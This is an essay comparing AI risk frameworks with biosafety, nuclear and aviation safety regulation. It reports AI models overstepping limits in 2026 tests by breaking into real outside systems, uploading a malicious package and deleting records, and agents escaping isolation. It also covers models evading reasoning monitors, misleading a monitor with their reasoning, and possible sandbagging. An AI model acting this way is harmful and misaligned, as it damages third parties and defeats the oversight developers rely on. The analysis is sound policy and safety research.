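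OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model in September, discusses "verbalized metagaming", a model's written reasoning about how its answer will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures in its tests of the model's behaviour did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. It said readers should consider the results alongside the evidence that the model recognised evaluations.

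OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, gave more indications of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card. The findings matter more together because testers often learn that a model has recognised a test by reading its reasoning. If a model can keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, testers will undercount how often it recognises tests.

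A model may recognise a test and still answer honestly. The OpenAI findings mainly concern whether models behave well, where the worry is that a model will follow rules more carefully when it expects someone to check. Assigning a safety level raises a different worry, that a model will sandbag, or deliberately perform worse than it can. Evidence that models notice tests makes sandbagging more plausible, but does not show that any model has done it to get a lower level.

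Anthropic looks for sandbagging by comparing a model's results with what it expected from the model's size, training method and earlier performance. The February 2026 Risk Report gives an example of a warning sign, in which a model's scores on risky tasks peak early in fine-tuning and then slowly decline, with no innocent explanation for why more training would make it worse. In that case, Anthropic would probably investigate and might revise its conclusions.

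This is a sensible check, but it works best for abilities that improve predictably. If nobody knows when a skill should appear, its absence is not suspicious. A model that concealed a new skill from the start would also show no decline.

Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in its current policy. The company expects to keep meeting its standards on sabotage, but says it cannot guarantee this for a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It also expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments. Reviewers would then have to consider whether the models had tampered with the evidence as well as the tests.

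### Can caution replace knowledge?

Biosafety rules also have to cover unknown hazards. Staff in a hospital laboratory do not know what is in a blood sample when it arrives, so they treat every sample as potentially infectious. The BMBL's rule for new relatives of BSL-4 viruses is cautious for the same reason.

Microbes can also gain abilities that nobody intended. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus and made it far more lethal. It killed even many mice that had been vaccinated against mousepox. This case is quite close to Amodei's car with a rocket boost, and the virus's earlier record would have been a poor guide to its new danger.

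As these cases show, a laboratory can assign a level without complete knowledge of the hazard. It can set the level provisionally, begin with strict precautions and relax them as evidence comes in. Anthropic took a similar approach when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. The approach works less well as models become more capable.

Developers who are unsure which level a model belongs at can provisionally apply a stricter one only if it has been written. Anthropic had not finished writing such a level when it released Claude Opus 4. Developers could decline to train or keep a model that might exceed every level they have prepared for, but they would have to decide before they knew what it could do.

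Caution is also easier to accept when it will probably end. Virologists can study a new virus for years, and once they know how it spreads, other laboratories can use the answer. AI developers may replace a model before anyone finishes studying it, and its successor needs a new assessment. Temporary safeguards can then become permanent without anyone learning whether they were necessary. That may be acceptable for a filter that blocks a narrow range of biology questions, but it is much harder to accept for a pause in training or for security that can stop a hostile state.

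Earlier AI models are also a less dependable guide to a new model's hazards than known viruses are to those of a new virus. A virologist with a new coronavirus can start from what is known about other coronaviruses, although an altered virus may not behave like its relatives. An AI developer can start from the previous model, but the comparison becomes less reliable with every large increase in scale. With its fivefold limit, Anthropic acknowledges that its conclusions about one model may not apply to a much larger successor.

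The reply fails most clearly if a model can influence its own assessment. A laboratory lowers a microbe's biosafety level when experiments show the microbe is less dangerous than people feared. A developer following the same rule would relax the safeguards on a model that performs poorly on dangerous tasks, but a model that was sandbagging would also perform poorly.

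## Can a model be contained the way a pathogen is?

A developer can guard a model's weights in roughly the way a laboratory guards a virus, by limiting where copies exist and who can reach them. Containing a model while it is running is much harder, because it may find and exploit security gaps in its environment. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers during tests that were supposed to be offline.

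### Containment in the 2023 policy

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy counted both theft and escape as containment risks, but its ASL-3 containment measures dealt almost entirely with theft. Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would probably not survive in the real world and would probably fail to get past even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights. It saw a small risk that a stolen model would later spread by itself if the thieves or others found better ways to train it.

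The early sketch of ASL-4 treated the model as a possible attacker too. Anthropic suggested housing such models in rooms built to the standards of intelligence agencies. Automated systems would monitor all use, including by staff, for attempts to copy the weights out or tamper with training. An alarm would trigger a shutdown, and red-teamers would have to confirm that the model could not do harm before the shutdown stopped it.

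Neither plan fully covered a model that attacks other computers over a network while its weights stay where they are. At ASL-3, the main protection against such attacks was a requirement to log internal use for at least 30 days and check the logs for unexpected attempts to act in the real world. Anthropic listed that requirement under deployment, so it was not one of the conditions for training or storing a model.

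### Barriers against microbes and barriers against thieves

Unlike the microbes that filters and airflow physically contain in a BSL-4 laboratory, a thief can study the defenses and wait for a lapse in security. A developer protecting model weights therefore has to consider every route in, including a bribed employee or a compromised supplier.

Stolen weights are also easier to use than a stolen microbe. Someone who takes a vial has to keep the contents alive and know how to grow them, and the organism may mutate. Copied weights are identical to the original, and because the original stays in place, the developer may not notice the theft. The thief needs expensive chips to run a large model, but can rent them.

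Anthropic's ASL-3 limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the same copy takes more than nine days. But the cap does little to stop a model from attacking other computers, because the commands for an attack may be only a few hundred characters long.

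The larger difference is that an AI company earns money by letting millions of people use its model. A BSL-4 laboratory publishes findings and may help develop a vaccine, but it never supplies Ebola virus to customers. The company can keep the weights in its own data centres, which makes this less drastic than releasing a virus, but the model's answers and actions constantly reach the outside world. Some customers may even use the answers to train an imitation. Anthropic's 2023 security plans included monitoring for this. Laboratories have no equivalent problem, because a virus can't be reproduced from a description of its effects.

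### Pathogen security law is the closer match for theft

American law treats the theft of pathogens separately from accidents with them. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people. Congress responded in 2002 with a bioterrorism law that greatly strengthened the Select Agent rules, which control dozens of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

A laboratory must register with CDC or the Department of Agriculture before holding one of these agents, unless an exemption applies. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. The laboratory must keep an inventory, get approval before sending an agent elsewhere, and report any theft, loss or release immediately. Inspectors may arrive without notice. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the rules apply whether or not the laboratory takes government money, and breaking them can lead to fines or prison.

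The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory, mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a higher biosafety level would have made no difference, because Ivins was trained and authorized to work in the laboratory.

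Most of the Select Agent rules could easily be applied to model weights. They could require a developer to vet everyone with access, record every copy, get approval before transferring a copy to another company, and report a theft immediately. Vetting matters most because insiders can bypass many other protections. The Select Agent rules focus on people with access, a group that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard stopped covering in May 2025.

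Two features of the rules for pathogens work poorly for models. The first is the inventory, which is weak protection for anything that can be copied. A scientist can take a trace of a culture and grow more without changing the number of vials in the freezer, and copying a model's weights leaves even less sign. The second is the list of named agents. Regulators can keep Ebola virus on a list for decades, but a list of dangerous models would need new entries every few months. Deciding which models belonged on it would require the same uncertain tests that developers already use to assign safety levels.

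### Five levels of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines each security level (SL) by the kind of attacker that will probably fail to steal the weights. An SL therefore describes a result, unlike a biosafety level. RAND illustrated each kind of attacker with a rough size and budget for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
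| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber forces | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 leading experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

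The budgets increase a millionfold from bottom to top, so a company can be well protected against attackers in one row and nearly defenceless against those in another. RAND's advice for the lower levels includes keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Its suggestions included completely isolated networks for training and research.

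The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy uses RAND's scale to recommend security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. For the weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research projects but does not commit to reaching SL4.

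Grading security by the attackers it can stop works better for theft than grading it by the facility, because the protection needed depends on who is trying to steal the weights. The scale is less useful when the danger comes from the model itself. A company could protect its weights well enough for SL3 and still connect a model to the internet by mistake.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Containment of AI models failed several times before anyone noticed. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) got out and that hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, after searching its own records, Anthropic reported three break-ins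 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

In September Anthropic published an assessment of all four. Each began as an exercise, built by the same outside company, in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden text. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that stop its released models from helping with cyberattacks, which is normal for such tests.

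Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real. The earliest incident, which was discovered last, happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

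In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models' reasoning was biased. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the same model, shown individual results from the run without the context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The research model's decision to stop may also have been luck, since it continued the attack in most replays.

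None of this was the kind of escape Anthropic had feared in 2023. The weights stayed where they were, and the company found no evidence that the models had tried to hide what they did or had pursued a goal beyond the exercise. It judged that they had been reckless in pursuing their assigned task, which is still serious when the task is a cyberattack.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it also argues that a model should behave well when isolation fails. A separate case supports this argument. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Many useful tasks require internet access, so a developer cannot rely on keeping a model offline permanently.

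In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so in about 30%. In all of those harmful runs, the newer models had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would act in a real one.

Monitoring gave mixed results as a second barrier. Anthropic's new system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour in the company's tests. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the stakes as not real. A laboratory smoke detector can't be misled by an argument in this way.

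### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI's containment failed again after the company had already tightened it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was strengthening its safeguards. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot.

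The incident appears to have done little direct harm, but it undermined OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had closed the gap and attacked the system again to look for other gaps. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had resumed training under tighter security by late October.

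The chatbot may not have been the only target. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when the article appeared.

OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment and look for further gaps. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate whatever runs inside them), new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Virologists have no comparable method, because a virus cannot be told to search for flaws in a laboratory's containment. However, a model good enough to find the gaps is also good enough to exploit them, and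 the next model may find gaps that this one missed.

The rules that followed divide a model's life into three stages and require a review before it moves from one to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company isolates a model during research, tests its behaviour and monitors it closely when staff use it, and protects against misuse and misbehaviour after release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

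Isolation is therefore strictest at the beginning and mostly gone by the end, when customers connect the model to their email and files. A laboratory never plans to open its BSL-4 room like this. Safety in the later stages depends on the review being right, much as safety in a laboratory that receives an inactivated sample depends on the treatment having worked.

### Familiar mistakes

The human errors in the Anthropic tests resemble those in past laboratory accidents. In Beijing in 2004 and Atlanta in 2014, staff moved samples to less protected rooms because they wrongly believed the microbes were dead. In the Anthropic tests, people left the cyber safeguards off because they believed the model was offline. In each case, people relaxed one precaution because they relied on another that nobody had properly checked. The involvement of an outside test builder also resembles the situation at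 Pirbright, where two organisations shared a site and no one was clear about who maintained the drains.

After an error, an AI agent may search for and find a small gap that a microbe, such as the anthrax bacteria in Atlanta, would reach only by chance. An agent with a task to finish may try one route after another for hours, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. This makes rare configuration errors more dangerous in AI than they would be in a laboratory.

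AI developers do have better records. A laboratory that discovers an infection often has to guess how it happened, whereas Anthropic could check what its models had written and done. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious as the four. But records help only if somebody reads them. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January break-in, so it went unnoticed for about seven months.

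Anthropic has asked METR to investigate independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This resembles the outside investigations that follow laboratory accidents, except that Anthropic volunteered for it and negotiated the terms.

### Do AI companies escape rules that virologists accept?

The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks the contrast between how virology and AI are regulated is absurd. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), a satire published in October, portrays AI companies as virus laboratories whose creations keep leaking into competitors, foreign countries and the Australian government. The laboratories boast about how dangerous their viruses are, admit to more leaks and carry on, while an imaginary member of the public keeps asking why nobody regulates them. Rasmussen notes that real virologists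 answer to their institutions and to local, federal and sometimes international rules, and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks.

The CDC can inspect laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens and suspend their research, but no federal law gives an American agency the same routine power over frontier AI developers. In July 2019, the CDC halted Select Agent research at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory after finding problems that included the treatment of its wastewater. The laboratory did not regain full permission to work until the following year. When OpenAI stopped training in 2026, the company itself decided when to stop and when to resume.

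California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But it defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts under certain conditions, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Many of the 2026 break-ins may therefore have fallen outside the law, since they damaged computers and privacy but are not known to have hurt anyone. The EU's AI Act goes further on containment by requiring companies that offer the most capable models in the EU to secure the model and the equipment it runs on.

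Rasmussen makes virology sound more uniformly regulated than it is. A private American laboratory that takes no NIH money and works with unlisted organisms may face few federal biosafety rules. In December 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through a wall and discovered an unlicensed private laboratory that held mice and vials labelled as HIV, malaria and the COVID-19 virus.

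The comparison also works better for oversight than for harm. A leaked virus can spread from person to person, while the agents in these incidents stopped when their runs ended. Rasmussen presents the piece as a thought experiment and says she cannot speak for other industries' practices. Her complaint about self-regulation does not depend on the two hazards being equally deadly, and the law mostly supports it.

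### Does keeping a model inside the company make it safe?

If release makes a model hard to contain, a company could keep its strongest models for its own staff. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, from 24 November 2026, reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating this. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and internal tests had shown that these models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

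Keeping a model inside the company does remove some dangers. Outsiders without access cannot jailbreak it or use its answers to train an imitation. A few thousand employees are easier to monitor than millions of customers, and the company can switch the model off without breaking anyone else's products.

Theft remains possible, however, and a model too dangerous to sell is an especially attractive target. Internal models may also be less restrained than released ones. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 happened mainly during testing and training, when the models had no customers. Those conditions were unusual, particularly in cyber exercises with the safeguards off, so the break-ins are a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in ordinary office work. But they do show that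 a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it.

Staff may also give an internal model more sensitive work than any customer could. Anthropic's current policy says that the danger of sabotage will at first be greatest inside AI companies, where models could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. A secret model would also get less scrutiny. The EU's rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the market, so they may not cover one used only internally.

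People inside the company are also a risk. If a company kept a very powerful model to itself, a small group would have abilities that nobody else had. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls strict enough that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to help cause a catastrophe.

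## What did nuclear power and aviation contribute?

AI developers borrowed the idea of testing a product before release and the practice of layering safeguards from nuclear power and aviation. They later borrowed the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI companies mostly left out a stated limit on the probability of harm and an outside body that can refuse permission, which are the two things that most constrain reactor operators and aircraft makers.

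### Certification before use

A new type of airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The manufacturer lists what each system does and works out what would happen if it stopped working or malfunctioned. It ranks these failures by the harm they could cause, agrees with the FAA on how to show that the worst ones are rare enough, and does the analysis and tests. The FAA then decides whether the evidence meets its rules.

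An aircraft manufacturer still has duties after approval. Some maintenance checks are compulsory, and a change to the design reopens the safety assessment. The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), allows for anything from a short statement that the old assessment still holds to a new plan for showing compliance. Reactor licences also carry continuing conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* lists limits on how operators run the plant and requirements for testing and maintaining equipment.

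AI companies adopted the pre-market testing that Anthropic cited in 2023, but they have no equivalent of aviation's certifier. AI models also change much faster than aircraft designs. One certificate can cover thousands of identical aircraft for decades, while an AI developer may replace a model within months.

A certifier can still miss a dangerous flaw. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft but delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a fault. Congress passed a reform law in 2020, and in response the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more weight on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times.

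Japan had nuclear regulators before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, but research cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) found that its system of nuclear governance had encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued. The paper still favours outside checks for AI, and argues that independent validation helped aviation innovate by making companies' legal liability more predictable. An AI licensing body could also come to overlook uncomfortable knowledge, especially if most of the people who understood the models worked for the companies.

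### Defence in depth

In a 1956 letter, the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that reactor safety depended on designers recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making those accidents acceptably unlikely, and protecting the public if one happened anyway. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces American practice from that letter.

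Defence in depth is meant to protect people from accidents that were not supposed to happen. In a typical power reactor, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes and a containment building surrounds the vessel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also favours sites in less populated areas and requires emergency plans, in case all the physical barriers fail.

Aircraft designers must assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. They use backup systems, keep those systems physically apart, add warnings and crew procedures, and leave margins for unforeseen conditions. According to the FAA, one of these techniques is seldom adequate by itself.

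Extra layers help most when they fail independently. Suppose two filters each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 1 in 10,000. If the same trick gets past both, they fail together on 1 in 100 and the second filter adds nothing. At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators. In aviation, the FAA asks manufacturers to look for shared causes of failure, such as a burst tyre that damages two systems at once or a design error that affects both.

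A backup also gives no protection if it has already failed and nobody has noticed. The FAA's guidance gives an example where a catastrophe requires two failures, one of them hidden. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is already present, the other part must fail no more than about once in a million flight hours to keep the combined risk at one in a billion per flight hour. The agency wants designers to add monitors where they can, because finding a hidden failure sooner reduces the risk. The open internet connection behind Anthropic's 2026 break-ins was this kind of hidden failure.

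Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment safeguards use the same layered design, but it is hard to establish how independent the layers are. Several layers are language models, which may share blind spots. One model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead the model monitoring it, as happened in the Mythos 5 incident.

### Putting numbers on accidents

American nuclear regulators at first had no method for calculating how likely a serious accident was. They checked that a plant could withstand particular accidents under pessimistic assumptions. In October 1975, the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated how likely serious accidents were by applying probabilistic risk assessment to commercial reactors.

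Analysts start with an event that could lead to an accident, such as a power cut, and trace which safety systems would then have to work. They break each system into parts, such as pumps and valves, and estimate how often each part fails. They multiply the probabilities along each sequence of events to get the chance of that sequence, then add up the sequences that damage the reactor core to get the total chance of core damage. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, both backup generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and in 1 in 10 of those cases operators do not restore cooling in time. This sequence would damage the core about once in 100,000 years.

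After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. In 1983 the NRC adopted several numerical objectives for a two-year trial. One was that the chance of a large-scale core melt should normally be less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If 100 reactors only just met this objective, there would be about one melt a century on average.

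The final policy of 1986 dropped the core-melt figure and kept two limits on deaths. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so the limit is about 1 in 2 million a year. The same fraction applies to cancer deaths among people within ten miles. The NRC also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. If cores melted once in 10,000 years of operation, the remaining protections would have to prevent a large release in 99 melts out of 100.

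Aviation's best-known safety figure is a limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours for each catastrophic fault. British officials working on Concorde derived it in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one accident per 10 million hours for all such faults together. To avoid adding up every possible fault, they assumed that an airliner had at most 100 catastrophic ones and divided that limit equally among them. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

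Neither American regulator relies on numerical targets alone. An aircraft design can meet the one-in-a-billion figure and still fail certification if experience suggests that the fault can happen. The NRC's safety goals do not replace its regulations, and it does not grant a licence based on the goals alone.

One reason for this caution is that the calculations can be badly wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a critic of how the NRC uses risk estimates, points to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The original estimates put an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, but recalculation reduced that to twice as likely. A difference as large as the original one, between plants this similar, reflects the analysts' assumptions more than the reactors themselves.

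### Assurance levels for aircraft software

Failure rates are much less useful for software. A pump wears out at a rate engineers can measure, but a programming error is present in every copy from the start and causes problems whenever the right conditions arise. Engineers can find such errors in a simple system by testing every possible state, but a complex system may have too many states to test, or no way to list them all. For complex systems, the FAA accepts evidence that the manufacturer developed them carefully, and expects more care where a failure would do more harm.

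The main software standard in aviation is DO-178C. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. The FAA describes the standard's guidance as a set of objectives, activities for meeting them, and evidence that the developer has met them. The table shows the FAA's limits on failures and the number of objectives at each level. The objective counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools.

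| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |
| Minor | Some discomfort; slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
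| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

The probabilities apply to failures of aircraft systems. Meeting 71 objectives does not show that a program will cause a fatal failure only once in a billion hours. The higher levels also require more checking by someone other than the person who did the work.

The International Federation of Airworthiness gives flight controls and autopilots as examples of level A, braking systems as level B and flight management systems as level C. A manufacturer can therefore concentrate on the most critical programs if it keeps faults in the others from spreading. A general-purpose AI model can't be divided this way. The same weights that help one customer with a recipe might help another with a virus, so the whole model needs the safeguards that its most dangerous ability requires.

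AI safety levels also cover different work from DO-178C. The aviation standard covers how engineers write software, and it requires them to link every line of code to a requirement and test every requirement. The ASL-3 standard mostly covers protections around a finished model, such as security and misuse filters. Nobody can trace a neural network's weights to a list of requirements, so AI companies could not simply copy the aviation standard.

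It is also unclear how much of aviation's good safety record is due to DO-178C. NASA researchers working for the FAA had to reconstruct the argument for why following the standard should be enough, because the standard leaves much of that argument implicit. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" would mean.

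### Calculating the risk from an AI model

The same kind of arithmetic can describe the danger that an AI model helps someone carry out a biological attack:

Expected extra deaths per year = attempts per year × chance of success without AI × (AI multiplier − 1) × deaths per successful attack

The AI multiplier is an attempt's chance of success when the attacker has the model, divided by its chance of success without the model. The figures below are purely illustrative.

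| | Low | Middle | High | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1 | 10 | 20 | Very little, since plotters hide their work |
| Chance of success without AI | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | Very little; there are too few cases to count |
| AI multiplier | 1.1 | 2 | 5 | Some evidence from trials, with wide margins of error |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Depends on the pathogen and the response |
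| **Extra successful attacks per year** | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.4 | |
| **Expected extra deaths per year** | 0.001 | 100 | 40,000 | |

The high result is 40 million times the low one. The high column is doubtful because it implies a successful attack every ten years even without AI, and no terrorist has killed close to 100,000 people with a biological weapon. Even without that column, the other two results differ by a factor of 100,000.

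AI companies can directly study only one input, the multiplier, and even the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners could not measure it precisely. Anthropic's limit for its planning test also covers only how much the model helps. Turning that limit into a limit on deaths would require the other three inputs.

The calculation covers one danger from one model and leaves out lives the model might save. It also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts, although easier attacks might attract more attackers.

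### Campos's case for ordinary risk management

Simeon Campos argued in 2023 that scaling policies did risk management wrong because they skipped its first step. In most dangerous industries, an organisation begins by stating how much harm it will accept and at what probability. It then looks systematically for ways the harm could happen, estimates the risk from each, reduces any risk above the limit and reports to the people who bear the risk. Anthropic and METR had started with capabilities, which are possible sources of harm, without saying how much risk remained below their thresholds.

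Campos thought this made the policies impossible to check. Anthropic had called an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to survive by itself in the real world. That could mean a chance of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and Campos doubted that the company could show the chance was below 1 in 1,000. If an "unlikely" disaster happened, nobody could tell whether the company had been careless or unlucky.

Campos also objected that the policies covered only dangers their writers had already thought of, although nuclear accidents have often surprised the people in charge. His other main complaint was that METR allowed a company to continue past its limits if less careful rivals posed a greater risk. Every leading company can believe its rivals are more dangerous, so Campos thought the exception defeated the commitment.

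As a remedy, Campos proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters and specialists. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that a given country would steal an ASL-3 model and the chance that the theft would lead to weapons or major cyberattacks, and it would publish its methods. Several people whom Campos asked informally put the yearly chance of extinction from such a system above 1%. An informal poll is weak evidence about the size of the risk, but it shows that readers understood "responsible" very differently.

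A common reply is that AI lacks the failure data and stable designs that such estimates need. Nuclear engineers have failure records for pumps, valves and generators, and can study the same reactor for decades, whereas AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates and soon replace each model.

Campos had already answered part of this. Nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had almost no severe accidents to learn from, and they improved their methods through use. In its 1986 policy, the NRC acknowledged that this lack of experience created large uncertainties. Campos argues that a developer that cannot estimate a risk has not shown that it is acceptable, so being unable to estimate it is a reason to hold back.

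The regulators' own documents suggest a stronger reply, which is that their goals and probability rules leave out the risks most like those from AI. The NRC's 1983 goals excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the agency saw no basis for measuring those risks. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of errors by pilots or mechanics. It also exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability rules because evacuations vary too much, and instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. Much of the danger from AI comes from malicious people, human mistakes and unforeseen uses.

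Campos also overstated how binding the nuclear numbers were. He cited the 1-in-10,000 figure for core damage as a requirement for reactor designs. According to the NRC's history, it was an objective that the commission tried out in 1983 and left out of the final policy, although its advisers continued to recommend it.

None of this excuses a company from stating a limit. When the FAA cannot use a probability, it still sets a requirement rather than letting the manufacturer choose one.

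### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take a position between Campos and the companies. They agree that a limit on risk is the more principled starting point, but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommend that companies state a tolerable level of risk, work out which capabilities would push risk above it, and base most decisions on those capabilities.

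The middle column of the illustrative table gives an example. Suppose a government decided to allow a model to cause at most one extra successful attack in 1,000 years. If there were ten attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the model could raise an attacker's chances by no more than a tenth. If there were only one attempt a year, it could double them. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts, which intelligence agencies might be able to estimate better than an AI company could.

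Working backwards would at least show where people disagree. Someone who thought a threshold was too loose could challenge the estimated number of attempts or the tolerable number of attacks, instead of arguing about whether a test score looked worrying. It would also be harder for a company to wait until it had seen its model's results before deciding what risk was acceptable.

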